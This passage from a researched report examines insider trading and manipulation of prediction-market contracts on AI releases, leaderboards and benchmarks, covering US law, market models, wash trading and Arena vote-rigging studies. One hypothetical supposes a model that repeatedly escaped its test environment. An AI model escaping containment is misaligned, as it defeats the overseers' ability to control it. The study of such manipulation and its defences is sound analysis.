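| Friend to whom the engineer passed the date | Depends on why the engineer told the friend, and on what the friend knew | Barred |
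| Hobbyist who studied the app's public code | No violation | Allowed |
| The lab itself | Probably not misappropriation, since it owns the secret | Barred |

The answers in the middle column are inferences from securities cases. The friend's position is the least settled, because courts usually ask whether the person who passed on the secret gained something by doing so.

### Wire fraud and the definition of a swap

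Prosecutors also charged both men with wire fraud, a scheme to obtain money or property by deception using electronic communications. It carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with 10 for the commodities charge. To support a wire fraud charge, however, the secret has to be "property". In *United States v. Chastain* (2025), an employee of OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, had bought items before OpenSea featured them on its home page. The appeals court held that confidential business information is property only if it has commercial value to the company that owns it.

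This explains why prosecutors called Google's data "commercially valuable", as quoted in OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026). A lab's launch date should qualify as commercially valuable quite easily, since a rival that knew it could launch first. It would be harder to argue that a lab's plan to replace an executive has commercial value, though a rival's recruiter might find it valuable.

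The commodities charge is open to a different objection. Rule 180.1 covers event contracts mainly because they are swaps, and the Ninth and Sixth Circuits have read that term narrowly in disputes over sports betting. Van Dyke's lawyers argued that a military operation, like a football match, is not inherently economic. Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026) reports the prosecutors' reply that holders of Venezuelan debt and companies linked to the country's oil could use the contracts as insurance. *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (Tupikova, 2026) reports their view that the contracts are swaps even under the Sixth Circuit's test. Judge Garnett left the question for trial.

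Another judge of the same federal court, Colleen McMahon, ruled in November that sports contracts on the exchange Novig are not swaps. The Block's *New York federal judge denies Novig's injunction bid* (2026) quotes a lawyer's count of ten rulings on sports contracts by federal courts in that circuit, all in favour of the states. A ruling by one trial judge does not bind another, but Spagnuolo's lawyers could cite McMahon's to argue that contracts on Google search rankings are not swaps either, since it is hard to name a business that would insure itself against the Pope's rank.

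Some AI contracts count as swaps and others may not. An insider who bet on a release date would have a weak defence against the commodities charge, while one who bet on an Arena rank might escape it. If a state convinced a court that leaderboard contracts are gambling rather than swaps, it would therefore also make it harder for federal prosecutors to punish people who cheat on them. Prosecutors could still charge wire fraud, which does not depend on whether the contract is a swap.

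Officials face firmer rules. Section 4c(a)(3) of the Act bars federal employees and agents from trading on non-public information they obtain through their positions, and section 4c(a)(4)(C) bars anyone from trading on misappropriated government information. Neither provision requires the information to be property. An official who knew when Claude Fable 5 would return to customers in the summer of 2026 and bet on the date would therefore have been subject to these provisions, regardless of whether a court thought the secret had commercial value.

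### Accounts abroad

Spagnuolo lives in Switzerland and traded on Polymarket's international platform. According to lawyers at Akin in Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*, the case may clarify how far the Commodity Exchange Act reaches foreign trading.

The Act's swap provisions apply abroad only to activities with a direct and significant connection to US commerce. In 2019, in a private lawsuit over oil prices, the appeals court that covers New York ruled that a domestic transaction is not enough for the Act to apply if the conduct behind it was predominantly foreign. Spagnuolo could argue that a person in Switzerland traded on a foreign platform with foreigners, and prosecutors can answer that the secret belonged to a Californian company, but neither argument looks decisive.

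The defence would be much weaker for an OpenAI engineer in San Francisco who reached the same platform through a VPN, because the engineer would have taken the secret and placed the trades in the United States, even though the platform was foreign. An employee in London, Zurich or Tokyo who bets on a US lab's plans is a harder case, though local law may apply. In 2025 Britain's Gambling Commission charged 15 people over bets on the date of the 2024 general election, under a ban on cheating at gambling. A launch date is a similar secret, but the British rule is of little use when nobody can identify the owner of the wallet that placed the bet.

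### What companies forbid

A company can dismiss an employee for trading on inside knowledge without proving that the contract is a swap or that the secret is property. Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) describes inquiries in March to more than 100 companies, law firms, banks, public relations firms and hedge funds, which turned up few explicit rules on such trading. OpenAI was an exception, as it had recently changed its policy to name prediction markets. General confidentiality rules often cover the same conduct, as Google's did, but an employee is more likely to think of a rule that mentions Polymarket.

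Employers also have a legal reason to act. Under section 13(b) of the Act, the CFTC can hold a company liable in civil proceedings for an employee's violation if the company controlled the employee and either knowingly induced the violation or failed to act in good faith, for example by ignoring warning signs. The Legal 500 raises this in connection with defence contractors, but the provision is not limited to them. A lab that learned of suspicious bets on its launches and never investigated would risk liability.

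Exchanges can also punish traders. Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi suspended a video editor at YouTube star MrBeast's company, Beast Industries, for two years and fined the editor $20,000. The editor had traded about $4,000 on contracts about MrBeast's videos, with "near-perfect" success, and later lost the job. The fine was about five times the amount traded, which should deter people who think they will be caught.

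### How insiders get caught

Polymarket's trades are public but its traders are anonymous, while Kalshi knows who its customers are but does not show the public who made which trade.

Public records exposed the Polymarket account AlphaRaccoon. According to Hively (2026), in *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets*, an outside observer noticed that 22 of the account's 23 bets had been correct, and the FBI then traced the cryptocurrency. Insiders tend to lose their anonymity at that stage because the money must eventually pass through a service that verifies its customers' identities. Polymarket maintains that it flagged the trader itself and cooperated with the authorities. An insider who made a few deliberate losing bets, used several wallets and won less would have been much harder to find.

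On 23 November 2026 the CFTC adopted a rule that should help detect insider trading on the exchanges it regulates. CNA reports that the rule replaces staff letters that had governed data reporting for fully collateralised event contracts since 2017. The proposal required exchanges to collect each customer's name, address, email, phone number, occupation and employer, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel. The CFTC wanted these details to detect insider trading and wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to fake activity.

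The requirements begin in stages. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, gives 29 January 2027 as the start of the new reporting regime, which implies publication in the Federal Register on 30 November 2026. National Law Review sets out the later dates, and together they give this timetable:

- 29 January 2027: the new reporting system starts.
- 26 July 2027: a further set of reporting duties starts.
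- About 30 November 2027: the last provision, section 16.03(g), takes effect. This appears to be the duty to collect traders' identity details.

An exchange that records its customers' employers could compare them with the subject of each contract and stop an OpenAI employee from buying a contract on GPT's next release. The check would miss an employee's spouse, an outside evaluator who works for several labs, and anyone who lies about their job. It also wouldn't cover Polymarket's international platform, where most of the suspicious bets on AI took place.

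### Do insiders make prices better?

Nobody knows more about a lab's plans than its staff, so their trades could carry information that no outsider has. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, made this case to Axios in 2025, saying the site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". If an engineer knows that a launch will slip and sells Yes until the price falls from 60% to 10%, everyone who sees the price is better informed, including people who never trade. On this view, banning insiders removes the best information from the market to protect people who chose to bet against better-informed strangers.

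But those strangers may stop betting, as a simplified version of a standard finance model shows (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985). Suppose a contract has even odds of paying $1. A share *m* of its traders know the answer, so they buy if it is Yes and sell if No. The rest buy or sell at random. A market maker trades with whoever comes next, cannot tell the two groups apart, and wants to break even.

If the answer is Yes, the chance that the next trader buys is *m* + (1 − *m*)/2, or (1 + *m*)/2. If the answer is No, only the uninformed buy, so the chance is (1 − *m*)/2. The two answers are equally likely at the start, and the two chances add up to 1, so after seeing a purchase the market maker should put the probability of Yes at (1 + *m*)/2. That is the lowest price at which it can sell a contract without losing money on average. By the same reasoning, the most it can pay for one is (1 − *m*)/2,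 so the spread between the two prices is *m*.

If 10% of traders are insiders, the market maker sells at 55 cents and buys at 45, a spread of 10 cents. An uninformed buyer pays 55 cents for a contract worth 50 on average and loses 5 cents. An insider who knows the contract will pay $1 gains 45 cents. There are nine uninformed traders for every insider, and together they lose 45 cents, so the market maker breaks even and the insiders' profit comes entirely from the uninformed traders.

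Outsiders who notice this will trade less, which raises the insiders' share and widens the spread again. The table starts from 10 insiders and 90 outsiders.

| Outsiders who remain | Insiders' share | Market maker buys at | Market maker sells at | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10% | 45 cents | 55 cents | 10 cents |
| 45 | 18% | 41 cents | 59 cents | 18 cents |
| 18 | 36% | 32 cents | 68 cents | 36 cents |
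| None | 100% | 0 cents | $1 | $1 |

At the end of the process nobody can profit by trading, so the insiders' knowledge never reaches the price. Real markets usually stop short of this because some people bet for fun and accept a loss.

The same model also supports the case for insiders as long as enough outsiders stay. The market maker learns from each trade, and with 10% insiders it takes 11 more purchases than sales to raise the price from 50% to about 90%. If the answer is Yes, 55% of traders buy and 45% sell, so this takes about 110 trades on average. A popular release contract can attract that many trades in an hour. A thin one, such as a weekly Arena contract on a single model, may expire first.

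Insiders reduce the profits that pay for analysts' research. This is a reason to ban only insiders, although the case for doing so seems weaker in the model, where a brilliant analyst and an insider are alike because a market maker loses money to both. Suppose an analyst concludes after a week's work that a contract at even odds is worth 60 cents. If 10% of traders are insiders, the analyst can buy at 55 cents and expects to earn 5. If 20% are insiders, the price is 60 cents and the analyst expects to earn nothing.

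The timing of insider trades makes the exchange worse for the public. An analyst can improve a price months before the event, while the wallets that bet on OpenAI's browser appeared less than two days before the launch. Knowing the date of a browser launch 40 hours early has almost no value to the public. Insiders also gain from keeping their information secret until they have finished buying. Judge Garnett made this point about Van Dyke, who would have lost the advantage if the operation had become public. So the incentive to "divulge information" leads insiders to reveal it only through the price, and only after they have kept it secret long enough to profit.

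On balance, the reply is stronger than the argument when a contract covers a launch date or another fact that the company will soon publish anyway. It is less convincing for facts the company would never publish, because outside analysis could not replace the insider's knowledge.

### An employee who knows of a danger

An engineer might learn that a model has repeatedly escaped its test environment and that managers plan to release it without disclosing this. If there is a contract on whether an outside evaluator will report a serious incident at the lab within a year, the engineer could buy Yes anonymously. The price would rise, journalists and regulators might ask why, and the engineer would receive some money for the risk. An engineer who fears retaliation may see this as safer than speaking out.

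Such a market would be a poor alarm. A price rise from 5% to 15% does not show which model is dangerous or what it did. In a thin market it may not even show that somebody knows something, since anyone with a hunch could have spent the $215 that would have moved the FrontierMath contract by seven points. If that contract had paid out, the buyer would have made about $605, which is little compensation for a lost career and a possible prosecution.

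The bet also gives the engineer a financial reason to keep quiet about the danger. The engineer makes money if the incident occurs and loses it if a warning to the safety team prevents the incident. An engineer might still give the warning. An employee who could cause the incident would pose an even greater problem, which falls under manipulation.

The law makes no general exception for good intentions. The engineer would still be using the employer's confidential information for secret trades, and whistleblower laws protect reporting a danger but not betting on it. Wire fraud might be harder to prove because a hidden safety failure has less obvious commercial value to the company, though the company would argue that secrecy protects its sales. California's frontier AI law of 2025 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to managers with the power to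 act. Such a report can include the test logs, which a market price can't convey.

A lab could collect the same knowledge without anyone breaking a duty by running a market for its own staff, as Google and Microsoft once did on other subjects. Employees could bet play money, or compete for small prizes, on whether a model will pass its safety tests or cause an incident after release. The company would have agreed to the trading, so nobody would be misappropriating its secrets. No outsider would lose money either. However, managers could close the market if its prices became embarrassing, unless a regulator or an outside evaluator also had the right to see them.

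## Manipulating the price, the score or the event

A manipulator changes the price of a contract, the score that settles the contract, or the event itself, whereas an insider bets on an outcome that somebody else has already decided. Changing the score or the event can make the bet itself profitable. Moving only the price usually loses money, so people who do it must want something other than the payout, such as a headline.

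### Why a false price should correct itself

The usual reply to worries about manipulation is that a false price attracts people who will correct it. If someone pushes a contract worth 20 cents up to 40, anyone who knows better can sell at 40 and expect to gain 20 cents per contract. In a 2009 model by Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea, a manipulator can even make prices more accurate. Other traders do not know exactly what price the manipulator wants, but they can guess the usual direction and allow for it. The part they cannot guess gives informed traders more to profit from, so more people take the trouble to become informed.

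In a thin market that profit may be too small to matter. For example, $215 could have pushed the FrontierMath contract from 23 to 30 cents. Suppose the true chance was 23% and a manipulator kept buying at 30 cents to hold the price there. Anyone who sold 1,000 contracts at that price would expect to make $70, after tying up $700 until the end of the year. That is a good return for someone who already knows the true chance, but too little to justify a week spent studying the benchmark.

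Correction can also fail when every trader reasons well, because outsiders cannot tell a manipulator from an insider. Suppose a contract has a 20% chance of paying and a burst of buying lifts its price to 40 cents. Such bursts might occur in 15% of cases where the answer is Yes, when insiders also buy, and in 5% of cases where it is No. By Bayes' rule, the burst raises the odds of Yes from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%. An outsider who works this out will leave the price near 40 cents, even if a manipulator caused the burst. AI contracts are especially prone to this problem, because traders know that lab staff have better information and that at least one has bet on it.

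### Experiments on moving prices

Laboratory results on manipulation are mixed. In 2006 Hanson, Oprea and David Porter gave each trader a partial clue about the value of an asset and paid some of them extra if its price was high. The other traders expected inflated offers and discounted them, and prices stayed as accurate as before. In 2013 Cary Deck, Shengle Lin and Porter tested well-funded manipulators whose only aim was to mislead people who used the price to make forecasts, and the manipulators succeeded. In a 2022 experiment by Lawrence Choo, Todd Kaplan and Ro'i Zultan, decision-makers who suspected manipulation made less use of the prices and chose worse policies, even when there was no manipulation.

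In early field experiments, attempts to move prices had only brief effects. Colin Camerer placed bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and the effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf made 15 bets in two linked markets on the 2000 US presidential election, and prices soon recovered.

The largest field experiment found that prices recovered much more slowly. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) chose 817 markets on Manifold, many of them about AI. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they made one trade in each of about two thirds of the markets, chosen at random, to move the price by five percentage points. Half of these trades raised the price and half lowered it, and the remaining markets served as controls. The average price gap between the raised and lowered markets was 10 points at first,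 about 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after a month and 5.6 after 60 days.

Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders. Those with an above-median number reversed 33% of the push in the first week, compared with 17% for the rest. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus reversed 47%, compared with 23% for the others, probably because traders could compare the price with an outside estimate, though this difference could be due to chance.

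No trade cost more than 200 mana, which was worth $2, so few users had much reason to correct the price. But a follow-up suggests play money was not the main cause. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. They moved each price by four points, at an average cost of $15.72, and prices in the raised and lowered markets still differed on each of the six days with full data.

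Polymarket's FrontierMath contract had 189 traders by June 2026, while markets in the main experiment had an average of 27 when their prices were pushed. But the contract rarely had much trading in a day, and recent trading volume was one of the better predictors of price recovery. A five-point push could plausibly last for weeks. A much larger push might fade faster, because other traders would find the new price hard to believe.

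A simulation in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain what makes a false price last. It models an election market in which most traders start with between $100 and $1,000, then adds a "whale", a much richer trader with a mistaken belief. The whale moved the price in proportion to its share of the market's money multiplied by the size of its mistake.

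The distortion lasted longer when the other traders updated their estimates slowly or copied the market price. In the model, a trader's new estimate is a weighted average of fresh evidence and the old estimate, with weight *s* on the old one. If *s* is 0.3, 9% of an old error remains after two rounds, but if *s* is 0.9, 35% remains after ten. The simulated traders received new evidence in every round, whereas someone trading on next year's benchmark scores may wait months for any.

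A trader can dominate an AI market with little money. For example, a trader with $5,000 could have dominated the FrontierMath order book in the spring of 2026.

### Trading with oneself

Some manipulators want to raise volume without moving the price. In a wash trade, a person trades with an accomplice or another account they control, which raises volume without really changing anyone's position. US law forbids wash trading. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, looked for it in all of Polymarket's order-book trades from November 2022 to October 2025. They scored each wallet on how often it closed its positions, then repeatedly adjusted the score towards those of the wallets it traded with. Wallets that constantly opened and closed positions with one another ended up with high scores.

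One study estimated that nearly 25% of all volume on Polymarket looked like wash trading, and it flagged 14% of the 1.26 million wallets. The share was 45% in sports markets and 3% in cryptocurrency markets. The weekly share peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose to about 20% in early October. Nobody can confirm these figures, since the owners of the wallets are unknown. At the time, Polymarket charged no fees and did not check identities, and some users expected it to give a new digital token to its most active traders.

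Dubach reports a median wash-trading share of 0.97% across 600 Polymarket markets in early 2026, with a maximum of 22.2%. The estimate is a lower bound because it counts only immediate round trips and trades between a wallet and itself.

Neither study gives a figure for AI contracts. But Polymarket's home page lists markets by 24-hour volume, so wash trades could draw attention to a contract and make its price look better supported. Some of the $7.5 million traded on Meituan in the January 2026 market on the top AI company could be wash trading. It could also come from people buying No at 99 cents for a small, nearly certain gain. Fees now discourage wash trading but do little at extreme prices. Even at Polymarket's highest rate, the fee on 10,000 contracts at 1 cent is about $7.

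### Rigging the votes

False votes can change a leaderboard's rankings. Arena hides which model wrote each answer, but users can often work it out. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) did so with more than 95% accuracy in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. In an offline copy of the leaderboard, they needed about 700 false votes to move the second-placed model to first. Casting those votes took about 45,000 prompts because the model they wanted to promote rarely came up.

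*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that hundreds of rigged votes were enough to raise a model's ranking in a copy of the leaderboard built from 1.7 million real votes. Also voting on pairs that did not include the chosen model made the rigging more efficient, because scores are relative and weakening a rival helps too.

Arena's developers worked with Huang and her colleagues on defences. Arena already had bot protection, limits on voting speed and checks for malicious users. In early 2025 it was adding logins and tests to tell people from programs, and it knew of no real attempt to rig the ranking at that time.

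Arena's text leaderboard has also grown, to over 5 million votes, and the number of false votes needed to move a model rises roughly in proportion to the total. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that, with about 100,000 real votes, it took fewer than 2,000 false ones to move a typical model up two or three places. Models near the top were harder to move than those lower down. A similar move for a typical model on Arena's board might take up to 100,000 false votes.

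The overall total can mislead, though, because what protects a model's score is the number of votes on that model. Suppose that a model wins half its comparisons against equally good rivals, and someone adds 100 false wins. With *n* genuine votes, its score rises by about

400 × log₁₀((*n*/2 + 100)/(*n*/2)).

That is 11 points if *n* is 3,000 and about one point if *n* is 30,000. A newly listed model's score is therefore far easier to move than an established model's. In mid-2026 Polymarket had a contract on whether the next Claude Mythos model would debut on Arena with a score of at least 1530, with $77,500 of trading, according to Struct. Such a contract settles on a model's first score, when it has the fewest votes.

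An attack would probably still be cheap. Even if each of Huang's 45,000 prompts cost 5 cents, the total would be $2,250, while Anthropic's June 2026 contract alone drew $1.81 million of trading. The hard part is getting thousands of false votes past Arena's checks. Outsiders cannot measure how hard that is, because none of these researchers attacked the live leaderboard.

### Testing many versions and publishing the best

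A lab can raise its Arena score without false votes, because Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels before they choose which one to launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million comparisons and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking.

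If a lab enters 27 identical copies of one model and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be, on average, about 10 points above the true value through luck alone. In practice the versions differ, so part of the winner's lead is a real improvement that lasts. The part due to luck shrinks as new votes arrive.

Arena replied that the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that it disappeared as more votes came in. It dismissed an estimate of over 100 points as the product of a simulation with arbitrary numbers. Even an 11-point lead matters for contracts because it could decide who is first at the end of the month, though voters would hardly notice it.

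Meta also entered a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it released. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this experimental model came second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users assumed it was the public model, which gave shorter answers without the emoji. Arena published over 2,000 of the comparisons and changed its rules.

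LMArena's policy of September 2025 requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. If a lab tested the model privately, the score stays "preliminary" until enough votes have come in after the release. LMArena now also publishes a log of changes to its method and a list of retired models. It did not accept Singh and colleagues' main recommendation, to publish every private score. Labs can still test several versions and withdraw the weaker ones.

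Kalshi's TOPMODEL terms do not mention preliminary scores, so a model could presumably win while its score was still labeled preliminary. Polymarket's rules for December 2026 exclude models marked "AutoEval", according to DeFi Rate, whose description does not mention preliminary scores either.

### Bitcoin contracts that traders did move

No one has shown that a trader rigged an AI leaderboard to win a bet. The best evidence that people will move a settlement value for money comes from Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, which each paid $1 if Bitcoin ended the window at or above its starting price. An oracle, a service that feeds outside data to a blockchain, supplied both prices by combining data from many exchanges.

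*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) compares trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the contract opened on 12 February 2026. After it opened, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50%. Prices then partly reversed within the next ten seconds. A price change caused by news would have lasted, so the reversal suggests that somebody was trading only to change the closing price.

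The study classed the tenth of windows with the most unusual last-second trading, about 1,600 of them, as manipulated. When the market gave one side a chance of at least 90% and the late trading pushed against it, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. Over two months, 821 wallets made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows, and ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

The profit figure needs some caution because Dai and colleagues identified manipulators partly by how much they had won, so some of the 821 wallets may have belonged to lucky traders. The reversals on Binance and the upset outcomes are stronger evidence because they do not depend on how the study chose the wallets.

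On 7 August Polymarket began to settle the contracts on an average price. From 14 August the average covered the last 60 seconds, so a push in the final ten seconds moved the settlement price only a sixth as much as before. In the 79 days before the change, 921 wallets made $7.4 million in manipulated windows, compared with $8,000 in the 79 days from 14 August. Near-certain sides that faced a late push lost 27% of the time before the change and 2.5% after it, which is about the rate in normal windows.

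Longer contracts were less exposed to manipulation, even without averaging. Last-second trading rose only about 7% for Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, because the price had usually moved too far from its starting point for a small push to change the outcome.

A leaderboard contract also settles at one moment, such as 10:00 AM, but an Arena score is based on votes collected over weeks. A false vote stays in the score until Arena finds and removes it, whereas a manipulated Bitcoin price reverses after ten seconds. Averaging the score over the last day or week would therefore protect Arena contracts less than averaging protected Bitcoin contracts, though it would reduce the influence of a model that appeared just before the deadline.

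### When the lab decides the outcome

The Bitcoin manipulators had to spend money in a market much larger than the one they were betting in, but a lab can change the outcome of a contract on its own conduct just by making a different decision.

Suppose a manager at a lab spends $25,000 on 125,000 Yes contracts, at 20 cents each, on a release by a certain date. If the release happens in time, the contracts pay $125,000, a profit of $100,000. If 20 cents was a fair price, the expected profit was zero, but the manager can raise it to $100,000 by making the release certain.

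The $25,000 is the position accountability level in Kalshi's leaderboard terms, which do not specify what happens when a position exceeds it. The figures above measure the position by the most the manager could lose, as Kalshi's rulebook does. If the level instead applied to the contracts' face value of $1 each, the manager could hold 25,000 contracts for $5,000 and make a profit of $20,000.

The level does not limit the total in either case. Each deadline in a series of release contracts is a separate strike, and an early release pays on all of them. The manager could also trade through a friend's account or on Polymarket's international platform. In practice, the order book is often the tighter limit. In April 2026, the offers on all 25 outcomes of an Arena market totaled $64,000, so nobody could have bought 125,000 contracts on one of them at 20 cents.

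A lab itself has little reason to delay a launch for a $100,000 trading profit. Suppose it earns $10 billion a year and expects a new model to add 5%. Each hour of delay then costs about $57,000, so the profit would cover less than two hours. That can still be enough if the contract expires at midnight and the launch was due at 11 PM.

The calculation is different for the manager, who keeps the profit while the company bears the cost of the delay. If being caught would cost the manager $2 million in lost pay, fines and legal fees, the scheme is profitable on average only when the chance of being caught is below about 5%. Delays have many innocent causes, so a manager who held the launch back for one more test might think the risk was lower than that. The CFTC's Rule 180.2 forbids deliberately manipulating the price of a swap, so it covers such conduct if prosecutors can prove intent.

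An AGI announcement is easy to make, but only a handful of people can make one for OpenAI, and a false claim could damage the company's reputation and perhaps its contracts. None of them would plausibly do it for $100,000. The danger for traders is that executives might announce AGI for reasons unrelated to the prediction market.

Tests are cheaper to influence. A lab decides which benchmarks it runs, how much computing power each attempt gets, and when it publishes the result. A lab whose model scored 91% on FrontierMath in December could wait until January to publish the score, at almost no cost. Epoch AI's own tests limit the lab's control over results for models Epoch can already use, but the lab may be the only tester of an unreleased model.

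### Motives larger than the bet

Meta presumably tested 27 versions to make Llama 4 look good, regardless of what traders had bet on the ranking. Labs advertise their Arena positions, which can influence customers and investors. People who bet on the leaderboard therefore face manipulation by companies that may hold no contracts.

An investor may care more about a prediction contract's price than its payout. Before Anthropic's IPO, news stories reported what prediction market traders expected the company to be worth. Someone who owned $100 million of its shares would gain $1 million if optimistic odds helped raise the share price by 1%. Moving the price of a thinly traded valuation contract would cost far less, though it is unknown whether share buyers pay attention to such odds.

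*Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) estimates the cost of moving a price that then appears in the news. It identifies 44,976 price moves of at least five points that came with heavy one-sided trading in 2024 and 2025, and matches 918 sentences in news articles to the markets they quoted. In the days after such a move, journalists cited the market about 33% more often than usual. Obscure markets took less money to move than prominent ones, but journalists rarely quoted them. As a result, the trading that accompanied a five-point move, divided by the chance of a citation, came to between $0.7 million and $1.0 million for both.

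That figure measures trading rather than losses, and a manipulator would get some of the money back. The same event could also have both moved the price and attracted the journalists. The main gap for AI contracts is that people other than journalists also quote prices. A lobbyist who wants lawmakers to believe that AGI is near, or far off, can move the price of a thinly traded contract for a few hundred dollars and cite it in a briefing without waiting for a newspaper to report it.

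Manipulation would be a bigger problem if governments based policy on these prices. In 2003 the US government cancelled a planned market on events in the Middle East, partly because critics feared that terrorists would trade to mislead their targets. Joseph Stiglitz warned that such prices could give "a false sense of security or an equally false sense of alarm". If a regulator promised stricter rules whenever the price of an AI accident contract passed 10%, labs would have a reason to keep it below 10% and campaigners a reason to push it above. Both would have motives beyond profiting from the bet. Their losses could attract better-informed traders, as Hanson and Oprea predict, but only if enough such traders were available.

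### Defences and what they cost

Each defence makes one kind of manipulation harder and costs honest traders something.

| Defence | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of many readings | A brief push just before settlement | The contract answers a slightly different question, and a real late change counts for less |
| Several resolution sources | Tampering with one source | Sources can disagree, which leads to disputes |
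| Reading at a random time | A push aimed at a known moment | Honest traders bear the extra risk of the draw |
| Delay before payout | False votes that the source finds later | Money stays locked for longer |
| Surveillance | Insiders and linked accounts | Traders give up privacy, and offshore platforms remain outside |
| Position limits | Large profits, and domination by one trader | Limits also stop well-informed traders from correcting the price |

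Averaging worked very well for Bitcoin. On Arena, averaging the final month's daily scores would require a rule for a model listed for only six days. If missing days counted as zero, a clearly better model released late in the month would lose.

Settling a contract on several sources helps against manipulation only if the sources are independent. The Bitcoin contracts combined prices from many exchanges, but traders arbitraged away any difference between them within seconds, so a large push on one exchange moved prices on all of them. Arena and LiveBench measure different things, and rigging votes on Arena would not change LiveBench's scores. But the two often have different leaders, so a contract that used both would need a rule for picking the winner in that case.

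An exchange could settle a market using a random hour from the last week and announce the hour afterwards. A one-hour push would then have a 1 in 168 chance of affecting the result. This would not stop false votes, which stay in the score until Arena removes them. A delay before payout would suit Arena better because it would allow time for that, but Kalshi would have to drop its clause that ignores later changes.

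The CFTC staff's March advisory on contracts that one person or a small group can decide suggests a model for surveillance. According to Mondaq's summary, exchanges should work with sports leagues, which could tell them whom to bar from trading. AI has no equivalent of a league, so an exchange would have to ask each lab for the names of people who can influence a launch. A lab may not want to reveal who works on an unannounced model, and its list would leave out suppliers and friends. Core Principle 3 still gives the exchange some reason to ask.

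Smart and colleagues favour considering limits on trade sizes or budgets where exchanges can enforce them. Older exchanges had very tight limits. PredictIt, for example, capped a trader's stake in a contract at $3,500 as of 2025. At a price of 20 cents, that cap would cut the manager's profit from $100,000 to $14,000, which is probably too little for a well-paid person to risk a career. It would also cut the reward for research that already pays badly. That may not matter much on thin AI contracts, because traders would run out of orders to fill long before they reached a $3,500 limit.

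### Which contracts are easiest to manipulate

The table ranks the five families of AI contract by how easily someone could change the outcome, starting with the easiest. The order is a judgement because researchers have directly tested only leaderboards.

| Contract family | Who could change the outcome | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Release dates | Managers, and perhaps engineers who can hold up a launch | Exposure, if the exchange knows who traded |
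| Company announcements, such as AGI | A few executives | Damage to the company's reputation |
| Benchmark thresholds | The lab that runs or publishes the test | The model must already be close to the threshold |
| Leaderboard ranks | Labs that test many versions, and outsiders with false votes | Arena's checks and the number of genuine votes |
| Legal and corporate events | Judges, regulators, boards and investors | Many people share the decision, mostly in public |

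Contracts on release dates are the most exposed to manipulation because a short delay looks ordinary and has little consequence for the person who causes it. They can also attract enough trading to make the bet worthwhile. Manipulating a contract by announcing AGI would take less effort, but everyone would know who made the announcement.

Benchmarks and leaderboards could reasonably swap places in this ranking. Leaderboards face more potential manipulators, because anyone with a computer can try to rig a vote but only a lab can hold back a test result. They rank lower here because no one can gain a large lead quickly without sending Arena many suspicious votes. A leaderboard contract on a newly listed model should rank higher.

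Lawsuit filings are the one clear exception to the last row. A court ruling is very hard to rig, but anyone can file a lawsuit for a few hundred dollars. A contract that pays if someone sues a lab by Friday would be the easiest of all to manipulate, unless its terms required a particular claimant or a case that survives the first motion to dismiss.

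## What the prices are worth as forecasts

A price can be a poor forecast even if nobody has manipulated it. The outcome of a single contract cannot show whether its price was a good forecast, because an event with a 22% chance will sometimes happen. Researchers therefore judge large numbers of prices together.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Prices are calibrated if events happen as often as the prices imply, so that about 30% of contracts priced at 30 cents pay out. If ten contracts each trade at 30 cents and three pay out, the prices were perfectly calibrated but did not help predict which three would pay out.

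The Brier score also rewards traders for telling the contracts apart. It is the average squared gap between price and outcome,

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p<sub>i</sub>* − *y<sub>i</sub>*)²,

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the price of contract *i* in dollars and *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the contract pays and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. In the example, each contract that pays adds (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and each of the others adds 0.3² = 0.09, so the average is 0.21. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

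If traders had instead priced the three winners at 80 cents and the other seven at 10 cents, they would have scored 0.019. Their calibration would have been worse, since every contract at 80 cents paid out and none at 10 cents did, but most people would prefer that forecast.

### Calibration by subject and deadline

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. For each group of contracts, Le fitted the equation

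ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b* × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the price and *P* is how often contracts at that price paid out. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, prices are calibrated. If *b* is above 1, prices sit too close to 50%, so likely events are too cheap and unlikely ones too expensive. If *b* is below 1, prices are too extreme. These are Le's values of *b* for Kalshi:

| Subject | 12 to 24 hours before closing | 1 week to 1 month | More than 1 month |
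|---|---|---|---|
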